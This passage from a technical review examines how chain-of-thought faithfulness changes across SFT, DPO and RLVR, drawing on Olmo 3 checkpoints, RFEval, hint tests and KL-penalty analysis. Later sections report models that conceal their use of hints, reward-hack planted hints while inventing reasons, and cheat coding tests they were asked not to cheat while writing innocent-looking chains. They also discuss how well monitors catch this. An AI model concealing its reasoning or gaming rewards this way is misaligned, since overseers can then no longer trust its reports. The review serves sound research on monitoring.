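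The judge's accuracy can differ between checkpoints, so each one needs its own human labels. Hint tests also require measuring how often each checkpoint switches answers without a hint. Suppose hints cause 20 switches at each checkpoint, and 10 of the chains mention the hint. The earlier checkpoint also switches to the hinted option 10 times by chance, without mentioning the hint, while the later one has no chance switches. The omission rate is then 20 out of 30 (67%) for the earlier checkpoint and 10 out of 20 (50%) for the later one. The rate falls by 17 points because the model's answers have become more stable, even though it discloses the hint's influence as often as before.

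For the dependence criterion, researchers should report each checkpoint's accuracy without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that larger models, and models that think first, did better mainly because they had effectively solved more problems before the response began. Training that lets a model solve more problems this early will raise the unfaithfulness rate under this criterion.

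### Crediting a stage with the change

A careful comparison of two checkpoints can show that one has a lower rate, but not that the training stage between them would usually lower the rate. Another run of the same stage with a different random seed might have had a different result, and an interval calculated by resampling questions doesn't include this variation.

Results can vary widely between seeds. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared the probability of a model's final answer given its full chain with the probability given a chain cut short. For Gemma models trained with SFT, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.72, depending on the seed. All the RLVR runs fell within that range, and the highest was 0.46. A researcher with one run of each could have concluded that chains mattered more after RLVR than after SFT (0.46 against 0.34) or less (0.46 against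 0.72). Mendi and Bent also warn that, with one run per training objective, variation between seeds can look like an effect of the objective.

Suppose a developer runs the same stage four times, and the unfaithfulness rate changes by +2, −1, +5 and +1 points. The average change is +1.75 points, but the 95% interval, based on the spread of the four runs, is about −2 to +6. If the developer had done only the +5 run, they might have concluded that the stage raises the rate.

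Even with several runs, researchers can't tell which part of a stage caused a change, because each stage has its own data as well as its own objective. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its comparison of public SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints observational for this reason. To test the effect of one part, researchers have to repeat the training without it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often a model accurately summarises a document when the model disagrees with the document's claim, and then repeated SFT and DPO without the safety data.

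The same study shows how easy it is to give a stage too much credit. With all the data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO, more than twice as large. But DPO started from the SFT checkpoint, so it added only 12.1 points. If the gap was zero before SFT, DPO added about 1.2 times as much as SFT did.

Results for one model family may also not hold for others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes this limitation of its comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints.

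### Scoring the same texts under every checkpoint

The comparisons so far judge each checkpoint on answers that it wrote itself. Zahraei and colleagues also tried a design in which the texts stay the same. They sampled summaries from the final Olmo-3-7B-Instruct checkpoint, divided them into faithful and unfaithful ones, and calculated how probable each summary was under the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. For a prompt x and a text y of |y| tokens, the score under checkpoint t is:

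s_t(x, y) = [log P_t(y | x) − log P_t(y)] / |y|

The score measures how much the prompt raises the log-probability of the text, per token. The researchers paired faithful and unfaithful summaries of the same document and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the faithful one scored higher. A fraction of 0.5 means the checkpoint has no preference.

This design has no composition effect, because every checkpoint scores the same texts. The judge also labels each text only once, so a change in the model's writing style can't change the judge's accuracy.

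However, a checkpoint's preference between given texts doesn't show how often it would write either kind. It may prefer the faithful summary in a pair even if it would almost never write either one. In the study, the checkpoints preferred faithful summaries more than half the time at every stage, but in the summaries that Olmo-3-7B wrote itself, the gap still grew from 5.0 points after SFT to 11.3 after DPO. Sampling all the texts from the final checkpoint may also put earlier checkpoints at a disadvantage, since they have to score text in a style that isn't their own.

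Whether the design works for chains of thought depends on the criterion. Researchers can sort chains by whether their steps are valid or whether they mention a hint, because neither varies with the checkpoint doing the scoring. Dependence isn't a property of the text, so any given checkpoint gives identical chains the same score, even when one was worked out and the other recalled, as in the triangle problem. Fixed texts can help explain a change in the validity rate, but the rate itself has to be measured from each checkpoint's own outputs.

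### A reporting standard

A published comparison of two training stages should report:

1. The faithfulness criterion, the judge, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each checkpoint.
2. The prompt template, temperature, length limit and answer format for each checkpoint, with an extra run to measure the effect of any difference.
3. The numbers of attempts, correct answers, unfaithful correct answers and correct answers without a chain. Readers can calculate accuracy, the unfaithfulness rate and the joint rate from these.
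4. The same counts within difficulty groups set from separate samples, and the split of the overall change into within-group and composition parts.
5. The share of questions that both checkpoints solved, and the rates on those questions with equal weights.
6. How often each checkpoint switches answers without a hint (for hint tests), or how accurate it is without a chain (for dependence tests).
7. An interval for the difference, calculated by resampling questions and keeping both checkpoints' answers to each question together.
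8. The number of training runs and the spread of their results. With only one run, the conclusion applies to the two checkpoints and not to the training stage in general.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which tests whether SFT, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation make chains easier to monitor, does well on some points and not on others. The researchers compared three models with their initial checkpoints on the same twelve tasks, and used the same three language models as monitors before and after training. But they used only one training seed, which limits what they can conclude about each method (the eighth point). They also trained for four epochs (passes through the data) with SFT and one with each of the other methods, so a difference between methods could come from the amount of training.

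## What do the released checkpoints of one model family show?

Companies that sell access to a model usually release only the finished version, so outsiders can't measure the model before and after each training stage. For Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists stage-by-stage checkpoints for Olmo 3, Olmo 2 and Tülu 3, and anyone can download them without asking permission. Because the training data is public, researchers can also check whether a question appeared in it, which helps to identify recalled answers.

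Open models also let researchers control what the model treats as its own reasoning. *RFEval* inserts flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought, which commercial services generally prevent. The researchers tried to get around this by presenting the flawed reasoning as an earlier message from the model. On mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the test 87% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 13%, largely because GPT-5.1 treated the text as the user's reasoning and criticised it. With the Olmo 3 checkpoints, researchers can also suppress the reasoning, as a test of the dependence criterion requires. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) did this by starting the model's output with an empty reasoning block.

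### Two branches that share a stage

Olmo 3 has a Think branch, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct branch, which doesn't. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. (A third branch, RL-Zero, skips the first two, so it suits studies of a single reinforcement learning run.)

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Instruct SFT checkpoint starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, although *Answering in the User's Variety* lists it directly after the base model. Think SFT uses about 2.3 million reasoning texts from two other models, and Instruct SFT then uses about 2.2 million examples without such texts. A comparison of the base model with Instruct SFT therefore covers two rounds of training, and the second teaches the model to answer without the long reasoning it learned in the first.

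### Reacting to a flawed argument

In the triangle problem, *RFEval*'s method would be to start the model's reasoning with a false argument, such as one that puts the hypotenuse at 17 cm and the perimeter at 34 cm, and let the model continue. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

1. In its ordinary output, the reasoning and the answer agree.
2. After the insertion, each part of the output agrees with the part before it or explicitly identifies a mistake there.
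3. The insertion changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer.

A model that follows the false argument and answers 34 passes, although its answer is wrong. A model that argues for 34 and then answers 30 without explanation fails the second condition. *RFEval* calls this a silent correction and counts it as an unfaithful correct answer. A model that points out the mistake and returns to 30 also fails under the published formula, because its conclusion hasn't changed. That seems harsh, and *RFEval* itself includes a self-correction among its examples of faithful responses.

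Twelve open models failed 49.7% of the time on a benchmark of 7,186 questions in seven subjects. This failure rate doesn't measure how often their ordinary answers are unfaithful. Qwen3-32B's ordinary outputs met the first condition 99% of the time, yet it failed 27% of the full tests.

The researchers also compared training stages for Olmo-3-7B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. They counted only questions on which the inserted argument contradicted the model's own reasoning. Coverage is the share of questions that meet this condition.

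| Version | Olmo-3-7B passed | Coverage | MiMo-7B passed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.9% | 42% | 59.3% | 69% |
| SFT | 61.4% | 70% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | 58.7% | 54% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 73% | 46.3% | 72% |

The inserted argument always supports a wrong answer, so the covered questions are those the model's own reasoning got right, plus those where it reached a different wrong answer. Coverage tends to rise with accuracy, so differences between checkpoints could partly reflect changes in which questions are covered.

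That effect could explain Olmo's small drop from the base model to SFT. If the SFT checkpoint still passed 65.9% of the time on the questions covered before, a pass rate of about 55% on the newly covered ones would be enough to bring the total down to 61.4%. It can't easily explain the later drop of 10.5 points. Coverage rose by only three points, so even if the model failed on every newly covered question, the pass rate would fall by about 2.5 points. (Both calculations assume that the questions covered earlier stayed covered.)

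The mix of subjects also affects the scores. MiMo-7B scored 12.4 points lower with SFT and reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone. But the lower-scoring version's coverage of mathematics questions, on which it did worst, was 97%, compared with 57% for the other version. Giving all seven subjects equal weight reduces the difference to 9.3 points, so about a quarter of it came from the mix.

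*RFEval* attributes the drop after SFT to RLVR, which doesn't reward coherent reasoning. This is doubtful for Olmo, because the released models go through DPO between SFT and RLVR. *RFEval* has no separate figure for DPO, so the 10.5-point drop could come from either stage. MiMo's 13.7-point drop is better evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause, provided that no other stage came between SFT and reinforcement learning.

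Even MiMo's drop may partly reflect a useful skill. *RFEval* breaks down the failures of the two MiMo versions trained with reinforcement learning. Multiplying those shares by the failure rates gives the following shares of all covered cases:

| Reason for failing | Reinforcement learning only | SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Output inconsistent after the insertion | 22% | 15% |
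| Insertion changed nothing | 16% | 37% |

The version with SFT was inconsistent less often because the false argument more often left its conclusion unchanged. In some of those cases the model may have ignored the argument without comment, but in others it may have spotted the mistake, as it should.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about another patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

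NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 10/30, or 33%, meaning the explanation removed a third of the errors. The main experiment used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and five predicting models. NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5% across 18 models.

The researchers applied the measure to Olmo 3. NSG stayed flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the final base model, then rose during post-training in both branches and at both sizes. It was highest, at 34.3%, for the 32B Think model after an extended round of RLVR. However, the second round of SFT in the Instruct branch lowered NSG below its level at the shared SFT checkpoint.

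This comparison avoids the usual composition effect, because every checkpoint gets the same questions and both right and wrong answers count. But the normalisation can create a trend even when explanations add the same number of points to the predictor's accuracy. If they raise it from 60% to 68% at one checkpoint and from 75% to 83% at the next, NSG rises from 20% to 32%. NSG also depends on how consistently the model answers. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes gives a different answer. Training that made a model more consistent could therefore raise NSG without improving its explanations.

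Most of the gain doesn't require the model's own explanation. When the researchers substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for instance from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models. That drop suggests that models have some information about themselves that others can't infer. But a rise from one checkpoint to the next could just mean that Olmo had learned to write clearer explanations. Repeating the substitution at each checkpoint would help to test this.

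The main results also concern explanations written for the user, not chains of thought. In the Qwen 3 models, chains of thought had a lower NSG than those explanations, possibly because the chains of thought were more than five times as long.

### Hints at four checkpoints

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot extended the earlier simple-hint experiments, which put a wrong answer in the metadata, to the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3. Dhoot used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, that the model had answered correctly without the hint in at least two of four attempts. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times. Dhoot had Gemini 3 Flash classify whether the outputs that gave the hinted answer concealed the hint's influence.

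| Checkpoint | Outputs with the hinted answer | Share of those that concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 1 in 10 | Highest |
| SFT | Nearly twice as many | 43% |
| DPO | Slightly fewer than after SFT | Over 50% |
| RLVR | Fewest | About the same as after DPO |

The post calls both declines in hint-following after SFT marginal, but that is hard to reconcile with a final rate below the base model's rate of 1 in 10. A smaller test on GPQA, with 60 questions and 10 outputs per question, showed a similar pattern.

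The base model's high concealment rate is weak evidence about its faithfulness. In 85% of its concealing outputs, it rambled, often repeating the question, and never engaged with the metadata. Others had no reasoning or gave the answer first. Chance probably also contributed. A model that answers half of these questions correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong options will choose the hinted option about 6% of the time without any hint. Chance could account for more than half of the base model's apparent hint-following, and in those cases the model would have no use of the hint to disclose.

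After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata hinted at a different one, and switched to it (49% of cases). After DPO, it often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation led to the hinted answer (42%), or reinterpreted the question to justify that answer (63%, with some overlap). Claude estimated these percentages, and Dhoot checked them by reading transcripts.

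After RLVR, 72% of the outputs that followed the hint cited other parts of the metadata, such as the question's success rate, instead of the planted answer. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on how strictly the judge applies the rule, so the apparent lack of change between DPO and RLVR may not hold under another judge.

The concealment rate could also rise because the model stops following hints in cases where it would have admitted using them. Suppose 20 outputs follow the hint and 10 of them admit it. If training teaches the model to reject the hint in five of the cases where it had admitted using it, 10 of the remaining 15 outputs conceal it. The rate rises from 50% to 67%, although no chain of thought has become less open. Measuring concealed hint-following as a share of all outputs avoids this problem. By the post's approximate figures, that share was about 8% after SFT and perhaps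 5% after RLVR, so it may have fallen while the concealment rate rose.

### Faithfulness to a document

Zahraei and colleagues measured their gap in faithful summaries between documents a model agrees with and those it disagrees with. They used 940 pairs of documents that differ only in the claim. A summary with a separate disclaimer can still count as faithful.

A model's reasoning can be faithful even when its summary is unfaithful to the source document. In 65% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's chains of thought, the model argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. Such a chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes why the summary departs from the document.

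Between SFT and DPO, the gap doubled in the 32B version of Olmo 3, from 12.3 to 24.7 points, much as it had in the 7B version. It grew even more in Tülu 3, from 6.3 to 26.1 points at 8B and from 4.2 to 31.2 at 70B. After RLVR, the gap fell to 23.2 points in the 8B Tülu model and barely changed in the 70B model, at 31.4.

Zahraei and colleagues consider safety training a primary cause on safety-related topics. When they trained their own models without the safety data, faithfulness on those topics improved by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 points after DPO. But the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so most of it must have other causes. They also rebuilt the preference pairs so that DPO favoured faithful summaries of opposing documents. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which suggests that the choice of preferred responses matters at least as much as the DPO method.

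When fixed summaries were scored under each Olmo checkpoint, the preference for faithful ones on safety topics dropped sharply at DPO and ended below the base model's. On other topics, it hardly dropped at DPO and ended above the base model's. Because every checkpoint was tested on the same summaries, a change in the mix of summaries can't explain these opposite overall shifts.

### Why the results point in different directions

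| Measure | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO | DPO to RLVR | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (*RFEval*) | Slightly worse | Worse over the two stages together | | Questions where the inserted argument contradicts the model's reasoning |
| NSG (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*) | Better | Better | Better | All questions |
| Concealment (Dhoot) | Better | Worse | Little change | Outputs that follow a wrong hint |
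| Gap (Zahraei and colleagues) | Not measured | Worse | Mixed | All documents |

None of these measures is a share of correct answers, so none gives the unfaithfulness rate at any stage. *RFEval* comes closest, because its covered questions include all those the model answered correctly after its own reasoning. Dhoot's cases are furthest from that rate, because every answer counted is wrong.

The sharpest conflict is between *RFEval*, where Olmo gets worse after SFT, and NSG, where it gets better. The different criteria may explain this, because a model can describe which features of a patient influenced its decision and still correct a planted mistake without comment. Different denominators probably don't explain it, because *RFEval*'s coverage barely changed after SFT and NSG uses the same questions throughout.

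The questions differ as well. NSG is measured on two-way decisions, mostly based on a short list of features, whereas *RFEval* includes mathematics and code, the subjects on which the 12 models it tested had their lowest pass rates (28% and 24%, compared with 70% for law). The choice of subject can also reverse a comparison. On mathematics, the version of MiMo-7B trained with SFT and reinforcement learning scored 26 points lower than the version trained with reinforcement learning alone, but it scored 8 points higher on law. Researchers would have to apply both measures to the same questions to separate the effect of the criterion from that of the subject.

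The results agree more about DPO. Dhoot's concealment rate and the summary gap both got worse at that stage and changed less consistently afterwards. *RFEval*'s result for Olmo fits this pattern if most of the drop happened at DPO rather than during RLVR. Testing the public DPO checkpoint would show whether it did. *RFEval*'s full test took 43 to 126 hours on a single GPU for models of about this size.

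## What happens to the rate during reinforcement learning?

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly push chains to become more or less faithful. In an idealised version of this training, the unfaithfulness rate on each question stays the same under the validity criterion. Real training differs from the ideal in several ways, and researchers have seen chains get better, get worse and stay the same.

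### The ideal solution

Many versions of RLVR include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) For each question, the goal is then the policy π with the highest value of:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the size of the charge. This problem has an exact solution. For an output y, which includes both the chain and the answer:

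π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the solution multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, regardless of its chain of thought. Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of the unfaithfulness rate, leaving the rate unchanged.

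Suppose exp(1/β) is 6, and the model gets the triangle question and a harder one:

| Question and policy | Correct, valid chain | Correct, flawed chain | Wrong | Unfaithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, before | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Triangle, after | 60% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Harder, before | 2% | 8% | 90% | 80% |
| Harder, after | 8% | 32% | 60% | 80% |

The rate for each question stays the same, but the pooled rate rises from 36% (18 of 50) to 43% (52 of 120) because the harder question now accounts for a larger share of the correct answers. If accuracy kept rising toward 100% on both questions, the pooled rate would approach the plain average of the two rates, 52.5%.

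The argument works for the validity criterion, because validity depends only on the text. Dependence is different. If the starting model gives the right answer after a certain chain with probability q, the same solution raises that probability to:

q × exp(1/β) / (q × exp(1/β) + 1 − q)

This also holds for an empty chain. A model that answered the triangle question correctly half the time without reasoning would do so 86% of the time with a factor of 6. More of its correct answers would then stay correct when the chain is removed, so the unfaithfulness rate under the dependence criterion would rise even within a single question.

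### Where real training departs from the ideal

A real model uses the same weights for every question, so unlike the ideal solution, which treats each question separately, it can't keep guessing only where the guess happens to be right. If guessing usually fails, training discourages it everywhere, including where it worked, and the unfaithfulness rate falls. A shortcut that works on most of the training questions spreads to the others too, and the rate rises.

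Training also uses only a few samples per question. If 5% of a model's outputs for a question reach the correct answer through a valid chain, a group of 16 samples has a 44% chance of containing none of them. Any correct answers in such a group come from flawed chains, which training then reinforces.

Length limits change the reward, because an output that runs out of tokens before it states an answer gets none. If careful chains of thought are longer than careless ones, they are cut off and go unrewarded more often.

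Some recipes, such as the widely used DAPO, leave out the KL penalty. Every policy that always answers correctly then earns the full reward, so the objective no longer determines the unfaithfulness rate.

### A theorem about a different quantity

Wen and colleagues proved that RLVR favours correct reasoning, which seems to conflict with the constant rate. They assume that a correct chain is more likely than a flawed one to end in the right answer. Let p be the share of all outputs with a correct chain, s the success rate of correct chains and f the success rate of flawed ones. With large groups of samples, the average advantages are:

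correct chains: (1 − p)(s − f) / σ

flawed chains: −p(s − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so training should increase p.

But p is a share of all outputs, not of correct answers. On the triangle question above, p doubles from 30% to 60% while the unfaithfulness rate stays at 25%. Flawed chains have a negative advantage on average only because most of them reach a wrong answer. Those that reach the right answer get the same positive advantage as valid chains.

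As the failures disappear, a larger share of the remaining flawed chains succeed. In the triangle example, f rises from one in seven to one in two. Wen and colleagues expect f to fall during training, which would help lower the unfaithfulness rate, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will. They also acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce the right answer, and that training could then reinforce incorrect chains.

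### Flawed steps in mathematics

The experiments in the same paper do measure the right quantity, the average share of correct answers that have correct chains, P(CC|CA). Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the chains. P(CC|CA) rose slowly from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. On the hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct chains.

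This average weights every solved question equally, so it avoids most of the composition effect. Newly solved questions can still affect it, but they probably pull it down, because flawed chains are more common on hard questions. The rise is therefore decent evidence that the unfaithfulness rate fell within questions. The main doubt is about the judge. The researchers checked it by hand on some of the hardest problems, but the judge's accuracy could have changed during training if the model's writing style did.

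Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *FAPO*. They used Qwen3-32B as the judge and counted a correct answer as flawed if any step was logically invalid. Before further training, 20% to 40% of correct outputs from three models were flawed. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct outputs stayed at around 30%.

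They also sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly, and found flawed chains mostly on questions with low accuracy. They interpret this to mean that flawed chains are an intermediate step toward sound ones as a model learns. But they compared easy and hard questions at a single point in time. If each question followed the same pattern during training, the share of flawed chains should have fallen as accuracy rose, but it did not fall.

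The two studies got different results even though they trained on the same collection of mathematics questions with similar recipes. Model size may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Ye's team found a much lower rate after RLVR than before it on the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Averaging could also explain the difference between the two studies. When the rate is a share of all correct outputs, hard questions get more weight as the model learns to solve them. The rate on individual questions could have fallen in both studies, with the changing mix of questions hiding the fall in one of them.

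The judges may also explain part of the difference. Ding and colleagues found that many models they considered as judges flagged trivial faults, such as unsimplified fractions. If a judge caught 90% of flawed chains but also flagged 25% of sound ones, a fall in the true rate from 10% to 2% would lower the measured rate only from 31.5% to 26.3%. Their own judge was more accurate than the small models they tested, and the measured rate did fall when they penalised flawed chains during training. This is evidence against the idea that false alarms kept the measured rate high, although the model may have learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Running both judges on saved outputs from both training runs, and averaging in both ways, would separate these explanations.

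### Does the answer come to depend on the chain?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the dependence criterion before and after RLVR. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain after each token and checks how likely the model is to give its original answer. Let p_k be the probability of that answer after the first k of T tokens, and p_T the probability after the full chain. Then:

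CIR = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one where "yes" has probability p_k and one where it has probability p_T. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 when the two probabilities are equal to 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the probability of answering 30 jumps from 0 to 1 three tenths of the way through the triangle chain, CIR is about 0.3. CIR is 0 if that probability is 1 from the start.

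The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), concerns the reader. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise

A vague chain scores 0 because the second model can't fill in what is missing without the question. SR is roughly a test of whether the chain is complete. It doesn't test faithfulness, since the recalled and copied triangle chains would both pass.

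Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and symbol manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B on a logic puzzle called futoshiki, its chain of thought shrank to "reasoning process here", copied from the template in the prompt.

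Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This threshold describes these 40 tasks and isn't a general rule. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

A further experiment suggests why the chains decayed. The researchers trained the model again on the same tasks, but made it answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the version without reasoning did slightly better, by about 5 points on average. On tasks with a higher score on either measure, the version with reasoning did better by 18 points. So the model learned to answer directly when it could, and nothing in the reward kept the chain useful. This fits the ideal solution, which would lower dependence by raising the probability of the right answer even after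 an empty chain.

These scores cover all outputs, not just correct answers. Rising accuracy could therefore lower CIR by itself, because removing a step tends to affect wrong answers more than correct ones. But rising accuracy can't be the main cause of the changes in CIR here, since the tasks with the largest gains in accuracy were the ones where CIR reliably rose.

What the model learned before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended close to zero, and first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained it to write the reasoning but not the final answers. These are the approximate scores after the reinforcement learning that followed:

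| Worked solutions used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy improved too, from about 30% with no worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Without worked solutions, the model may have been unable to write a useful chain of thought for these tasks, leaving reinforcement learning with nothing good to reinforce.

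The researchers could also raise both scores without worked solutions by adding CIR or SR to the reward. Accuracy stayed about the same, and rewarding one measure generally improved the other. A model could earn a higher SR just by repeating the question in its chain, so they also scored the chains after removing restatements of the question and still found an improvement.

### Hints during training

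Anthropic expected that training on harder problems would make Claude rely more on its chain of thought, and therefore mention hints more often. It trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on difficult math and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. The share of counted chains that disclosed a hint at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, in relative terms. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

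Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar early gain in two open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They asked how well a monitor reading the chain could tell whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity, so a monitor that catches 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. The gains, averaged over the two models, depended on the training data:

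| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat exaggerated, because the best of several noisy checkpoints will usually beat the starting point even if training has no effect. But picking the best checkpoint can't easily explain why some kinds of data helped so much more than others. Better task performance didn't reliably come with a higher score.

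The score tended to be higher at checkpoints where the model's outputs were less random. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training narrows the model's reasoning to fewer patterns, which are easier to monitor. A less random model also switches to the hinted answer by chance less often, so part of the improvement could come from more consistent answers rather than from chains that disclose more. The score also rose when the model attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall when the answer drew more on the chain. This isn't what one would expect if the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning.

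Harder training problems didn't help here. After 400 training steps on mathematics, the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.39 with easy problems and 0.21 with hard ones. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it received little reward to learn from. This doesn't refute Anthropic's hypothesis, which concerned a much stronger model that could solve many of its problems. Allowing longer outputs during training also lowered the score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192.

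### When the reward favours a shortcut

The model disclosed its use of hints much less often when it was rewarded for using them. In another experiment, Anthropic planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. Using such hints is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. It often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

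In a June 2026 post, UK AISI reported that a KL penalty can make unfaithful reasoning more common. The researchers gave models coding problems that they solved less than 2% of the time, told them about three ways to cheat the tests, and asked them not to use these. The reward depended on passing the tests, and the models learned to cheat. A chain of thought counted as unfaithful if it didn't match the output, for instance if the model cheated without mentioning it.

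In three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32B, the reasoning chains were consistently less faithful with the KL penalty than without it. In one pair of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70% of the chains were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

UK AISI's explanation is that the penalty acts as a hidden reward on the chain. It lowers the reward for every token that the starting model would have been less likely to write, and the starting model usually writes about solving the problem honestly. Cheating on these tests requires no written reasoning, so the model can submit the cheating code for the reward and still write an ordinary-looking chain. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the code, the share of unfaithful chains roughly halved. A successful hack received a reward of 4, and subtracting 0.5 when the chain was unfaithful made the chains almost fully faithful.

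The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the penalty's ideal form, because the ideal solution would keep the mix of chains that the starting model writes when it cheats. If the starting model rarely cheated but nearly always mentioned it when it did, the trained model would nearly always mention it too. However, the usual training method applies the penalty to each token separately and gives a chain no credit for making the code that follows less surprising. That could suppress an honest chain even where the ideal solution would keep it. Collecting enough examples of cheating by the starting model would show whether training had changed the mix.

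These rates cover rewarded hacks, not ordinary correct answers. They are still partly relevant to correct answers because a memorised answer, like a hack, earns the reward without any written reasoning, so the reward does not encourage the model to mention where the answer came from.

### When the chain and the answer disagree

Models that read images can drift more visibly. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on counting and spatial questions. They call a response faithful if the conclusion of its chain matches the final answer. If the chain supports option A but the model answers B, the response is unfaithful, and the chain would also fail the validity criterion.

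Zhao and colleagues tracked accuracy and the share of all responses that were both correct and consistent. On ordinary questions, accuracy rose during training while the correct and consistent share generally fell, so the rate of inconsistency among correct answers must have risen. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while the correct and consistent share falls from 65% to 60%, the rate rises from 7% to 25%. Adding geometry problems or misleading captions to the training data didn't prevent the decline in that share, but giving credit only for correct answers that were also consistent helped keep the reasoning chains and answers in agreement. Zhao and colleagues warn that results varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

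The models may have drifted because such questions barely require a chain of thought. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning of five models that others had trained from the same base model, accuracy on five benchmarks changed by at most about 6 points and often rose.

A gap between correct answers and correct reasoning can also open and then close during training. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks, such as finding which of several people is tallest. They used supervised training on reasoning chains and answers, not reinforcement learning. They measured the gap as the share of outputs with a correct answer but an incorrect chain. It started near zero, grew, and shrank again late in training. On harder tasks, it grew larger and took longer to close.

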